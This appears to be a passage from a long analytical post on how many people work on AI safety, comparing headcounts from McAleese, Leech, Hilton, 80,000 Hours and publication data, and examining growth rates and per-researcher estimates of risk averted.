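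A third commenter expected the discount to change over time. General progress in AI at first provides theory and tools that help with alignment, but as the field grows it branches into more topics, and a smaller share of new work is relevant to any one problem. If so, applying the 80% discount to later years would count too much adjacent work, unless alignment became a central topic of AI research.

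Academics seem to have since become more interested in AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, who called safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science. Answering a forum question from Vaipan in about 2024, McAleese said he suspected that academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations. When an academic starts working on alignment deliberately, their work counts as direct rather than adjacent, and the discount for not trying to solve the problem no longer applies.

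### Counting publications

Publications are another measure of the wider field. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a machine learning model to find AI safety articles in a large collection of research papers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The yearly number rose by 312% over the period, especially sharply in 2023.

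The definition behind these figures is very broad. ETO tried to include anything commonly linked to AI safety, security and related concerns, and warned that the model sometimes includes articles that do not belong. The figures leave out articles published only in Chinese and research that is not public.

ETO has since moved the period forward to 2019–2024, according to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, and improved its data on authors' employers. Its updated page, *AI safety*, lists 646 articles with at least one author from Carnegie Mellon University, 588 from Tsinghua University and 494 from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. McAleese's 2025 table has a single Chinese row, with 10 FTE. Even if most of the articles from the two Chinese institutions have little to do with existential risk, a few dozen relevant researchers would make that row a serious undercount of Chinese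 work.

The 2% can also be applied to Leech's model. If safety articles take as much work as other AI articles, safety work accounts for 2% of his 84,000 to 103,000 academics, or about 1,700 to 2,100. That figure covers safety in ETO's broad sense, so it still has to be multiplied by the overlap with long-term safety and then discounted. The invented overlap of 20% and Leech's discount of 80% leave 67 to 82 direct equivalents, compared with 520 in the earlier example.

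Most of the gap arises because the example assumed that 13% of academic AI work bears on the safety of present systems, while ETO's model found about 2%. The 13% could still be right, because a paper on a more capable system may help safety without mentioning it. ETO's model would probably miss such a paper, whereas Leech's formula would count part of it. On the other hand, ETO's figures include papers by the self-described field, which Leech counted separately. The 2% is the only measured share here, and it suggests that large estimates of adjacent work depend mostly on papers that researchers do not present as safety research.

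### From papers to researchers

The 45,000 articles average 7,500 a year, but the number of researchers behind them depends on how much work an article takes. If each article has four authors who each spend one month on it, a year's articles take 2,500 researcher-years. If each author spends six months, they take 15,000. Counting authors would not help, because someone who worked on one safety paper would count the same as someone who spent the whole year on safety. McAleese's author counts for OpenAI and DeepMind have this problem.

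Adding up institutions' article totals does not give the number of researchers. ETO counts an article for every organisation with at least one author on it, so a paper written jointly at Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua appears in both totals. And Carnegie Mellon's 646 articles could come from a few prolific groups or from hundreds of people who each wrote about safety once.

University researchers need papers for their careers, but many people at safety organisations don't write them. According to Transformer, the AI professor David Krueger found that safety researchers outside academia mainly said they didn't publish in traditional venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy. Many post on LessWrong instead.

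Companies do not publish some of their research. Transformer reports that from around 2022, firms such as OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what staff could publish, and a former OpenAI employee described a large internal review of papers and blog posts. Converting articles to FTE at a single rate would therefore overcount university researchers relative to those at companies and non-profits.

Including blog posts helps only partly. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of research, covers posts as well as papers, but its compilers used only public information and acknowledged that this threw their results off by an unknown factor. They also found that they mostly captured work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about.

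### Giving the work a value

Citations do not supply the weights that Leech wanted, because they measure how much other researchers use or discuss a paper. A robustness method, for example, can be popular because it makes products more reliable. ETO found that AI safety articles had an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, but the higher average does not show that the articles reduce existential risk.

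*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* rates whole areas of research by how helpful they are to existential safety. It gives 1 out of 10 to out-of-distribution robustness, which concerns how systems cope with conditions unlike their training data, and 3 out of 10 to agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed agents reason and decide. If these scores were used as weights, three robustness researchers would count as much as one in agent foundations. However, the author called the scores "entirely subjective", and a score of 3 need not mean three times the value of a score of 1.

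Judgements of relevance can also vary widely within one area. A reader of Leech's post who worked on bringing AI into hospital radiology believed that over 90% of research on explaining AI systems was irrelevant to existential safety, but thought that studies of a model's internal mechanisms were relevant and still neglected. Giving all research on explanation the same weight would undervalue those studies and overvalue the rest.

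The choice of weight affects the estimate of risk averted per researcher. Suppose direct and adjacent technical work together avert 100,000 microdooms, 1,000 people do direct work, and 2,600 academics do adjacent work. Dividing by all 3,600 gives about 28 microdooms each, but this counts an hour of general robustness research the same as an hour of alignment research.

With an 80% discount, the 2,600 academics count as 520, and the averages are about 66 microdooms per direct researcher and 13 per academic. With a 98% discount, they count as 52, and the averages are about 95 and 2. Shlegeris's guess of 70% would give 70 microdooms per direct researcher if no academics were counted. Publication data can show that people outside the listed organisations do safety research, but not whether an academic in this example averts 13 microdooms or 2.

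## Expert guesses and estimates that combine several counts

Before McAleese published his first list in September 2022, people who needed a headcount usually used a round number. Most of these numbers were between 50 and 200 technical researchers, and few people explained whom they had counted. 80,000 Hours later combined several counts into one estimate, but its current figures are again judgements by people who know the field.

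### Round numbers before 2023

McAleese collected the earlier figures in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. The lowest was about 50 people working full-time on technical AI safety, which he took from the news site Vox and dated to 2020. But the figure already appears in a copy of the Vox article, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, that the blog TheWAY (2018) posted on 27 December 2018. The article gives no source for the figure beyond the phrase "it has been estimated".

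The later figure of 400 has also been misdated. In March 2024, Vaipan asked on a forum what had become of it and dated it to 2020, but McAleese and Hilton both arrived at it in 2022. Anyone who uses these wrong dates will get the growth rate wrong.

McAleese cited a presentation's estimate that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on technical alignment in 2021. That category is narrower than technical AI safety.

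Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in a 2022 Twitter thread that there were 100 AI safety researchers. He multiplied about 10 groups by about 10 researchers each, and added that the number had been about 30 in 2017. He was arguing that the field was not saturated, and compared his estimate with more than 100,000 people working on AI capabilities. McAleese thought the capabilities figure was far too high, because he would count only researchers who advance the state of the art.

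McAleese's table, which can be used to check Todd's multiplication, names 21 technical organisations with an average of 9.4 people each. Todd was therefore right about the size of a group but assumed half as many groups. Six of the 21 had started only that year. Todd's method also leaves out everyone outside a group, such as the independent researchers and students among the 80 people in McAleese's "Other" row.

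A range of 100 to 200 comes from tlevin (2022), in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, a forum post addressed to followers of effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. A footnote lists what went into it:

- a figure of "fewer than 100" for 2017
- a figure of "around 50" for 2018
- 430 people in a survey of the EA movement who said they worked on AI, including governance
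- close to 100 facilitators of a course on technical AI safety, most of whom did not work in the field

None of the four figures is a count of technical researchers in 2022. Two are older round numbers, and the "around 50" matches Vox's figure in size and date. The range of 100 to 200 is partly based on the lower figures, so it does little to confirm them.

| Figure | Year it describes | Who it covers | Basis |
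|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 2018 | Full-time technical | Vox article, no source named |
| Under 100 | 2021 | Full-time technical alignment | Presentation |
| About 100 | 2022 | Researchers in AI safety groups | Todd, 10 groups of 10 |
| 100–200 | 2022 | Full-time technical | tlevin, from four other figures |
| About 300 | 2022 | All work on existential risk from AI | 80,000 Hours, from a database |

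McAleese also listed a LessWrong post from 2022 that claimed about 150 full-time technical researchers.

### The argument over 100 to 200

Leech commented under tlevin's post that 100 to 200 was a serious undercount. His own 2020 count of the self-described field, which he made alongside his model of academic work, had already reached 300, and he called it extremely incomplete. Readers challenged that count row by row.

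| Organisation | Leech's figure for 2020 | Objection in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 41 | Entire staff of 24, including visiting fellows and assistants |
| MIRI | 40 | 9 people on its research staff page |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 34 | 4 people in its AI safety research group |
| AI Impacts, a research group | 7 | At most 0.2 FTE on technical work |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 5.8 | A national security think tank, not a centre for alignment research |

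Some of these objections compare counts of technical researchers with a count that also includes other staff. Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, noted that Leech had included strategy and policy staff and thought they made up half of the field. The technical half of his 300 is 150, which falls inside the range he was disputing. The low technical figures for AI Impacts and the Oxford institute do not show that Leech was wrong to count their strategy researchers.

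The rows for MIRI and CHAI are harder to defend this way. Leech said that well-connected people had told him MIRI had many more staff than its website showed, and that he had counted PhD students at CHAI. In the Oxford institute's count, he had included a scholars' programme that he expected to grow, but it did not. Shlegeris thought the numbers had been far too high in 2020 and still were. Leech said he was happy to defer, but wished he had more than one person's opinion.

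Another reader asked Leech how large the field was by then. He guessed that 600 people were working seriously on at least one alignment project. tlevin replied that the figure of 100 to 200 meant full-time equivalents (FTEs), and Leech then guessed that the same 600 people amounted to 350 FTEs, which he called a "dumb guess". If they avert 100,000 microdooms together, the average is 167 per person or 286 per FTE.

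Locke_USA, a commenter in the thread with more than three years in AI policy, also guessed, with low confidence, that around 25 people were doing relevant, high-quality work in the area, and would have doubted any list of more than 75. This guess covers only work aimed at government policy and leaves out the broader strategy research that other counts include under governance, so it does not necessarily contradict McAleese's much higher count of 86 non-technical researchers.

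### Hilton's combined estimate

In December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its figure from 300 to 400, and Benjamin Hilton explained the change in a forum post the following month. His estimate, in full-time equivalents, counts researchers, engineers and other staff working directly on reducing existential risk from AI through technical safety, strategy or governance. He left out people still training for this work and all indirect work, such as research on other harms from AI or efforts to prevent wars between great powers.

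Leaving out trainees can greatly reduce a count. tlevin noted that 89 of about 970 people at an EA conference in Boston had listed technical AI safety research as an area of expertise. Of the first five alphabetically, four were undergraduates and one was a PhD student.

The boundary between direct and indirect work is less clear. Hilton excluded machine learning engineers who build systems that safety researchers might use but that have another main purpose. One reader objected that many researchers outside the count do work that is technically indistinguishable from that of researchers inside it. On this view, whether work counts as "direct" depends partly on what researchers say they are trying to do.

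Hilton estimated the number in three ways. For the first, he went through the organisations in AI Watch, a database of groups in the field and their staff, and judged how many full-time equivalents (FTE) at each one met his criteria. He warned that AI Watch might be missing data on some organisations, count some people twice, or include people who had left.

For the second, he divided Leech's organisations into technical and governance groups. He then adapted Leech's percentages for relevant academic work to his own definitions and added an estimate for academics outside computer science. For the third, he took McAleese's 2022 tables and moved a few organisations between categories.

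| Input | Technical FTE (90% interval) | Governance FTE (90% interval) | Sum of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| McAleese, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |

Hilton combined them with a geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

technical: ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

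governance: ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

The counts sum to 419. Hilton published an estimate of about 400 people, three quarters of them doing technical work, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000 for the total. If the field averts 100,000 microdooms, the average is 250 per person with 400 people, 500 with 200 people, and 100 with 1,000 people.

### What the averaging does

A geometric mean suits guesses that may be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction, and a very high number affects it less than it affects an ordinary average. The three technical figures have a geometric mean of 312 and an ordinary average of 348. If the Leech figure were 1,160 instead of 580, the geometric mean would rise to 393 and the ordinary average to 541.

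Combining the counts is sensible if 580 is high by chance. But much of the gap probably comes from academic work, which Leech's method was designed to include and an organisation-by-organisation count mostly misses. If so, the counts define the field differently, and 312 is a compromise between two definitions. For an estimate of only staff at recognised organisations, it is better to leave out the Leech figures, which lowers the total from 419 to about 340. A number closer to Leech's 680 is more suitable if academic work is meant to be included.

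The close match between the totals from AI Watch (347) and McAleese (348) is partly luck, since one includes 151 governance staff and the other 81. The inputs are also not independent. McAleese's and Leech's lists share several organisations, including CHAI, MIRI and the Oxford institute, and Hilton adjusted all three inputs under the same rules. If his idea of direct work was too narrow, all three figures are too low, and averaging them does not correct the error.

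Shared errors also affect the interval. Hilton assumed that each input was roughly lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The three technical ranges then combine to about 170 to 580 if their errors are independent, and to about 110 to 890 if the inputs are all too high or all too low together. The upper limit is 3.4 times the lower limit in the first case and 8 times in the second. In Hilton's published interval for the whole field, the upper limit is 5 times the lower, so he did not treat the three inputs as fully independent.

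### Support staff

Hilton separately estimated the number of people in complementary roles, such as operations staff. He used AI Watch to calculate the ratio of researchers to all staff at organisations with enough data, then applied it to the field. His mean estimate was 770 FTE, with a 90% interval from 2 to 2,357. The interval is so wide that readers can conclude little more than that the number is below a few thousand.

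Adding the 770 to the 419 direct workers gives about 1,190, nearly tripling the denominator. For a total of 100,000 microdooms, the average per person falls from about 239 to 84. This total for 2022 would exceed McAleese's 1,100 for 2025.

The mean implies 1.8 support staff per direct worker, which seems high for small research groups. According to a comment under *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, AI Impacts' website listed two researchers and two support staff in 2022. At that one-to-one ratio, the total would be about 840.

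Whether to include support staff depends on what the average is for. Dividing by researchers alone credits them with everything their managers, recruiters and accountants made possible. That may be acceptable when comparing research jobs, but it overstates what a funder gets for each salary, because a new researcher usually needs some additional support. The average per researcher also does not apply to someone considering an operations job.

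### From 300 to 400 in two days

The earlier figure of 300 also came from AI Watch, and McAleese reported its 90% interval as 100 to 1,500. Hilton wrote that the rise to 400 reflected a better estimate rather than a notable change in the number of researchers. About 200 of the 300 did technical work, compared with about 300 of the 400. The governance estimate stayed at about 100, so nearly all of the increase came from re-estimating technical work.

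Hilton had spent three or four hours on the rougher estimate and about two days on the new one. He stopped because he did not expect more work to change any decision. 80,000 Hours uses the number to judge how neglected the problem is, and he thought a field of 400 people was as clearly neglected as one of 300. He also thought further work could not easily fix the errors in the data, and much of the uncertainty came from judgement calls about whom to count.

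This is a good reason for someone choosing between causes, since both figures are far below the few thousand FTE that one commenter, judging by similar past problems, suggested would be the minimum needed. It is a weaker reason for someone estimating risk averted per person. If the total averted is 100,000 microdooms, changing the count from 300 to 400 people cuts the average from 333 to 250 microdooms per person, so someone using the older figure would have overstated the average by a third.

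### Present figures

80,000 Hours now gives a much higher estimate, "a few thousand people", in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which it has revised since the start of 2026. It cites a 2025 analysis that found 1,100 people, the total in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. It suspects this is an undercount because, it says, the analysis covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. That reason is not quite right, since McAleese also listed broad policy institutes, but his method does miss many safety researchers at universities.

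The 80,000 Hours estimate of a few thousand people also covers more subjects. It counts people who focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, which include small groups seizing power, easier access to bioweapons, the welfare of digital beings and war between great powers on 80,000 Hours' list. Someone who works on one of these may not appear in a count of AI safety researchers.

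To show how small the field is, 80,000 Hours compares it with the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has more than 8,000. Those figures include support staff. If the count of a few thousand for the field covers only people who work on the risks themselves, the comparison makes the field look smaller than it is.

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives a narrower figure of "probably around 1,000" people working on AI alignment and control, and puts the number for many other risks in the tens. The two pages are hard to reconcile unless many people work on governance. Ten other risks with 50 people each would add only 500 to the 1,000, and McAleese's 500 non-technical staff would bring the total to about 2,000, with some people counted twice.

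The figure of 1,000 is plausible for technical work as a whole. It is well above McAleese's 604 but close to 940, the corrected total that uses Olson's count for the AI companies. That total is only weak support, because there are doubts about what Olson counted.

Todd gave a newer estimate in reply to a newsletter reader, who remembered 80,000 Hours using a figure of 200 in about 2021 and asked whether anyone had analysed how many people worked on each risk. Todd was "pretty confident" that the number for misalignment was in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. He based this on knowing the organisations in the field, and added that many of the other main risks got less attention.

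Todd's answer rules out a very large field but leaves a wide range of possible sizes. Dividing 100,000 microdooms among 1,000 people gives 100 each, while dividing them among 9,000 gives about 11. He also said that 80,000 Hours had commissioned more recent estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, but that they had not been published.

Other writers have begun to combine these figures. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a forum post about recruiting people in mid-career, puts the field at "roughly 1,100 to a few thousand people" and repeats the comparison with the Nature Conservancy and the World Health Organization. The low end matches McAleese's total, and the high end matches the estimate by 80,000 Hours. The higher number also covers a wider set of risks, so the range is not a margin of error around a single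 count.

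## How much of the rise from 2020 to 2025 is growth and how much is wider counting

The most quoted figures, 50 people for 2020, 400 for 2022 and 1,100 for 2025, imply that the field grew by 183% a year until 2022 and by 40% a year after that. The first rate is a very poor measure of growth because Vox's figure of 50 covers only full-time technical researchers and was already in print in 2018, while the 400 also includes governance staff. The second rate is more useful because McAleese made both counts, but his list of organisations was much longer in 2025 than in 2022.

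### The counts side by side

| Year | Count | Figure | Range | Who it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, often dated 2020 | Vox | 50 | – | Full-time technical researchers |
| 2020 | Leech | 300 | – | Technical, strategy and policy staff and some PhD students, without adjacent academic work |
| 2021 | Presentation | Under 100 | – | Full-time technical alignment researchers |
| 2022 | tlevin | – | 100–200 | Technical FTE |
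| 2022 | McAleese | 363 | 140–761 | Technical and non-technical researchers, with some students and trainees |
| 2022 | Hilton | 400 | 200–1,000 | Technical and governance staff and some adjacent academic work, without trainees |
| 2022 | Hilton | 770 | 2–2,357 | Support staff only |
| 2025 | McAleese | 1,104 | – | Technical, governance and campaign staff, with few academics |
| 2026 | 80,000 Hours | A few thousand | – | People working on a wider set of AI risks |

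Counts for the same year differ by more than the field grows in a year. Hilton had three estimates of technical work for 2022: 196, 267 and 580 FTE. At 26% a year, a field would take more than a year to grow from 196 to 267, and nearly five years to grow from 196 to 580. A growth rate calculated from two people's counts may therefore reflect only differences in how they counted.

### Growth between McAleese's two counts

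McAleese's rounded technical count doubled from 300 to 600 in three years. That is growth of about 26% a year, because the cube root of 2 is about 1.26.

| Basis | Technical | Non-technical | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded totals, 2022 to 2025 | 26% | 71% | 40% |
| Unrounded totals of the tables, 2022 to 2025 | 30% | 78% | 44% |
| Curve fitted in 2022 | 28% | – | – |
| Model fitted in 2025 | 21% | About 30% | – |

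The unrounded rates are higher because McAleese rounded the 2022 figures up by more than the 2025 ones. They are calculated from 604 technical FTE and the printed table's 489 non-technical FTE.

Uncertainty about the starting count affects the growth rate much more than rounding does. McAleese's 2022 range for technical researchers was 99 to 558. At the extremes, growth to 604 in 2025 was 3% a year if the true 2022 figure was 558, and 83% a year if it was 99. If the errors in the 2022 estimate are independent, the range narrows to roughly 200 to 375, which gives growth of between 17% and 45% a year. The 2025 count has no range, so these growth rates don't include any error in it.

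*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a non-technical growth rate of about 30%, based on linear models. In a linear model, the field gains the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth falls as it gets bigger, and the 30% can only be some kind of average.

In McAleese's two counts, non-technical work grew more than twice as fast as technical work, although one commenter thought that governance had grown more slowly than technical safety, even in the last three years. The same commenter compared the fitted 21% annual growth for technical safety with growth of 30 to 40% a year in AI capabilities research. But the 21% comes from a curve covering 15 years, and the two counts suggest 26 to 30% a year for the most recent three, which would leave little or no gap.

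### Why the fitted rates are not observed history

McAleese had a list of organisations with their founding years and present staff, but not a headcount for each past year. He used a rule to estimate the earlier figures, then fitted a curve to the resulting points.

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* assumes that each organisation's staff grew in a straight line from zero, while *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* assumes that it stayed constant. In the comments under the 2025 paper, McAleese gave the example of an organisation that started in 2015 and had 10 FTE in 2025. Under the old method it counts as 1 FTE in 2015, 2 in 2016 and so on up to 10, while under the new method it counts as 10 in every year.

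The 2025 table lists Google DeepMind with 30 technical FTE and a founding year of 2010. Under the straight-line rule, it gains two people a year, so it has 10 in 2015, 20 in 2020 and 24 in 2022. Under the constant rule, it has 30 in all three years. McAleese's figure for DeepMind in 2022 was 20, which is closer to the straight-line estimate.

For Anthropic, which started in 2021 and has 40 FTE in the 2025 table, the straight-line rule gives 10 in 2022 and the constant rule gives 40. McAleese counted 15 in 2022, so his 2025 curve uses a figure for that year that is more than twice his estimate at the time.

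The constant rule overstates the counts for past years and so lowers the fitted growth rate. Applied to the whole 2025 technical table, it gives 386 FTE for 2022, compared with the 277 that McAleese counted that year. Growth from 386 in 2022 to 604 in 2025 is only 16% a year. The rule also produces sudden jumps, such as from 56 FTE in 2015 to 108 in 2016, because five organisations and research groups dated to 2016 enter at their full 2025 size. A commenter who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing such research, and McAleese agreed that his figure for that year was too high.

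The straight-line rule has the opposite fault when an organisation hires quickly and then stays the same size. McAleese pointed this out when he suggested returning to a version of the rule. Neither rule allows for teams that shrink, and organisations that closed before he made his list may be missing from it. Leaving them out would make earlier totals too low and growth look faster than it was.

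The choice of rule matters most for 2020, because nobody counted the technical field that year with McAleese's method. The table behind his 2022 curve has 237 researchers. If each organisation in it grew linearly, the same organisations had about 107 researchers in 2020, and growth from 2020 to 2022 was 49% a year. If each had always been its 2022 size, they had 168 in 2020, and growth was 19% a year.

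Both figures for 2020, 107 and 168, are well above Vox's 50. The technical half of Leech's 300, about 150, falls between them, although some readers thought his count was much too high. The technical count for 2025, 604, is 3.6 to 5.6 times the two 2020 figures and 12 times Vox's. Even the lower multiples partly reflect wider counting, because the 2025 count comes from a longer list.

### The forecast for 2025

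McAleese's 2022 curve predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025. His 2025 analysis originally counted 620, which made the prediction 22% too low. The corrected count is 604, which reduces the prediction's error to about 20%.

The forecast looks fairly good, and most of its error came from a low starting point rather than from underestimating growth. Its curve passed through about 200 researchers in 2022, well below the 277 in the same post's main table. Growth of 28% a year from 277 gives 581 by 2025, 4% below the later count.

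The longer list also affects the test, because 143 of the 604 FTE are at organisations that existed by 2022 but were not named in that year's technical table. Without them, the 2025 total is 461, slightly below the forecast instead of above it. Removing all 143 overcorrects if those organisations have grown since 2022. But since the result depends on whether they are included, the test cannot show whether 28% was too low.

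McAleese also applied the technical growth rate of 28% a year to the whole field. In early 2024, answering Vaipan's question about the old figure of 400 people, he used that rate to estimate that the field had grown to about 580 in a year and a half. The same rate gives about 840 by September 2025, but he counted 1,104. Most of the gap comes from non-technical work, where his count rose much faster than 28% a year.

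The 2022 post gave two forecasts of when the technical field would reach 1,000. Its curve rises from about 200 in 2022 to 1,000 by 2028, which requires growth of 31% a year. Its conclusion forecasts a rise from 300 in 2022 to 1,000 by 2030, which requires only 16% a year. These forecasts imply about 450 and 470 for 2025, so the count of 604 is well above both.

### Sorting the increase by organisation

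Comparing the names in McAleese's tables gives a better idea of how much the list widened. The comparison below sorts the 2025 organisations into three groups: those listed in the same table in 2022, those founded before 2023 but not listed there, and those founded in 2023 or later.

| Group | Technical 2022 | Technical 2025 | Non-technical 2022 | Non-technical 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named in 2022 | 197 | 223 | 76 | 166 |
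| "Other" rows | 80 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Founded by 2022 but not named then | 0 | 143 | 0 | 128 |
| Founded in 2023 or later | 0 | 238 | 0 | 195 |
| Total | 277 | 604 | 86 | 489 |

A few rows required judgement. The 2025 table dates ACS, a research group in Prague, to 2023, but McAleese listed it in 2022, so it belongs with the organisations he had already named. The comparison also treats the 2025 row for Vincent Conitzer as the Carnegie Mellon lab he leads, which McAleese listed under its own name.

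The 128 non-technical FTE that he had not named make up 26% of the non-technical total. They include 18 at The Future Society, 16 at the AI Objectives Institute, and 15 each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. The 143 technical FTE include 20 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, 20 at MATS and 18 at Constellation, a research centre.

If all these organisations had as many relevant staff in 2022 as in 2025, and the "Other" rows are excluded, the technical field grew from 340 to 604, or 21% a year, and the non-technical field grew from 204 to 489, or 34% a year. Together they grew from 544 to 1,093, or 26% a year, compared with 44% a year from the unrounded totals. The total in McAleese's tables tripled in three years, so on this assumption the field doubled and wider counting multiplied the total by another 1.5.

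Wider counting raised the non-technical total more than the technical one. The non-technical total rose by a factor of 5.7, with growth and the longer list each contributing a factor of about 2.4. The technical total rose by a factor of 2.2, with growth contributing a factor of 1.8. The headline rates of 71% for non-technical work and 26% for technical work therefore exaggerate how much faster non-technical work was growing.

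The assumption probably makes the 2022 field too large. Some of the unnamed organisations started only that year, including the 12-person Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, and others must have hired since. If they had half their present staff in 2022, the field grew by 39% a year, close to the headline rate of 40%. Some of their people may also have been counted already in the "Other" rows, as MATS participants were. The staff of an older organisation that took up AI safety only after 2022 would also be real growth, although they are treated here as an omission.

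Other errors make wider counting look like growth. The Leverhulme Centre's rise from 4 to 25 falls in the group of organisations that McAleese had already named, but most of it probably came from including more of the centre's existing research. The newest organisations include campaign groups such as PauseAI, ControlAI and the advocacy side of MIRI. McAleese might have left these out of his 2022 post even if they had existed, because the post was about researchers. Advocacy groups dated 2023 or later account for 46 of the 195 FTE.

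### What the new organisations add

The tables' strongest evidence of real growth is the 433 FTE at organisations founded since the end of 2022. McAleese could not have missed these in 2022, because they did not yet exist. They account for about 40% of the 2025 total and 59% of the net increase since 2022. A few entries continue older work under a new name, such as MIRI's 5 advocacy staff, who are listed with a founding year of 2024.

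Governments set up several of the largest organizations. The UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have 135 FTE in total in McAleese's tables. Public bodies like these have clearer start dates than small research groups, whose members may have worked on the same questions at a university before the group had a name.

Established technical organisations contributed much less. Those named in 2022 grew from 197 to 223 FTE, and Apart Research accounted for all of that increase, growing from 4 to 30. The others totalled 193 in both years. Anthropic's growth from 15 to 40 offset the closure of MIRI's technical team, the Future of Humanity Institute and Sam Bowman's group at New York University.

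This lack of growth is hard to believe for the large AI companies. McAleese's figure for OpenAI fell from 20 to 15, and several readers thought his figures for the companies were too low. According to comments under the 2022 post, OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, had about 20 members at one point, and an earlier alignment team probably had 5 to 10. If the companies hired many more safety staff after 2022 and McAleese missed them, the omission would make his tables understate real growth, even though their longer list has the opposite effect.

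Several established non-technical groups did grow. The forecasting group Epoch AI went from 4 non-technical FTE to 20, with another 5 in the technical table. Readers who checked the 2022 figure put it at about three to five, so most of this increase is probably hiring. The Centre for the Governance of AI rose from 10 to 40, but the tables don't show how much of that is new staff and how much is a more generous estimate.

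### Measures that do not depend on the list of organisations

McAleese found about 45 researchers with the label "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. This is growth of about 88% a year, even faster than in his non-technical table. Researchers choose the label themselves, so his longer list of organisations doesn't affect the count. But adding a label is easy, and some people may have done it because the subject had become fashionable. A profile also doesn't show how much of someone's time goes to existential risk. The increase is evidence of rapid growth in the subject, but it doesn't confirm that the number of FTE rose sixfold.

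ETO's yearly count of AI safety articles, broadly defined, grew by about 33% a year between 2018 and 2023. ETO applied the same model to every year, which avoids the problem of a changing list.

For work closer to existential risk, McAleese's summary of *Understanding AI Alignment Research* was that new Alignment Forum posts and preprints rose from under 20 in 2017 to over 400 in 2022, or more than 80% a year. Posts grew much faster than preprints, and McAleese dated the forum to 2018, so some of the rise must come from people gaining a new place to publish work they would otherwise have shared privately.

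The training programme MATS had about 31 fellows in the summer of 2022. By late 2025, according to Kidd, it supported 100 fellows twice a year and wanted to expand the next year's summer and winter groups to 120 each. The rise from 31 to 100 fellows per group is growth of about 48% a year. MATS has since added a ten-week autumn fellowship, making three fellowships a year (MATS 2026).

These numbers measure how many people enter training, and most fellows are in the programme for only a few months. If each fellowship lasts ten weeks, 200 fellows a year supply about 38 researcher-years during their training. Their later careers matter more. Kidd reported that 80% of people who took part before 2025 now work on AI safety. If the same share of 200 fellows a year stayed, MATS alone would send 160 people a year into the field, more than the average increase of 109 a year in McAleese's technical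 count. Both figures could be right, because some fellows already worked in the field, some go into governance, and other people leave. Still, the difference suggests that the technical count could be missing people. Kidd was raising money for MATS when he gave the 80% figure, and the larger groups of 2025 may not do as well.

*AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a post by Kidd, puts the growth of the field's "deployed research talent" at a factor of 1.25 a year, compared with 2.2 for mentor applications to MATS and 1.8 for applications from would-be fellows. This 25% growth rate is very close to McAleese's 26%, but it may not be an independent measurement. Kidd had shared data with McAleese, his post links to McAleese's analysis, and he did not explain how he arrived at the rate.

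Applications are a poor guide to the size of the field because they have grown faster than places in training programs. According to a reply under *AI safety undervalues founders*, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025. Some rejected applicants may find safety work elsewhere, but an estimate of growth based on applications would include many people who never entered the field.

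Readers of the same post also disputed whether the larger groups contain the same kind of researcher. One said that half the people finishing a MATS programme could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Someone who had attended both an early and a recent programme thought most fellows were very concerned about that risk, but had met some who seemed never to have considered it. Kidd answered that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding test scores had all improved.

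The disagreement affects the headcount because McAleese's 2022 definition covered work done to reduce existential risk. An interpretability researcher with no interest in that risk may still do useful safety work, and a count by organisation would include them once a listed group hired them. Their arrival is growth if safety research is defined by its subject, but wider counting if it is defined by its purpose, even if the list of organisations stays the same.

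## Published estimates of risk averted per researcher and the headcounts in them

Published estimates of the average contribution to AI safety run from 0.01 to 286 microdooms per person. The lowest comes from dividing 100 microdooms among 10,000 people, and the highest from dividing 100,000 microdooms among 350. The headcounts differ by a factor of about 29, and the guesses about what the field achieves differ by a factor of 1,000. Some estimates instead give the marginal contribution, which in one model is a sixth of the average for the same field.

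### Three models of a field of 350 people

The three models in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* all start from 350 people. That is close to McAleese's 363 for 2022, although the post describes the 350 only as the people currently working in AI safety. The post calls the models "extremely naive and simple" and assumes that existential risk from AI is above 20%. The models contain no dates or career lengths, so "one more career" in their results means one more place in the field.

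The first model has diminishing returns. The reduction in risk grows with the logarithm of the headcount, so each doubling of the field lowers the risk by about the same amount, whether from 350 to 700 people or from 50,000 to 100,000. A field of 100,000 people, the post's ideal size, lowers the risk by 20 percentage points compared with no field. In this model, one more career averts 49 microdooms.

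The post describes this curve in words and prints no formula. The following reconstruction fits the description and gives the published result:

total effect = R × ln(N + 1) / ln(M + 1)

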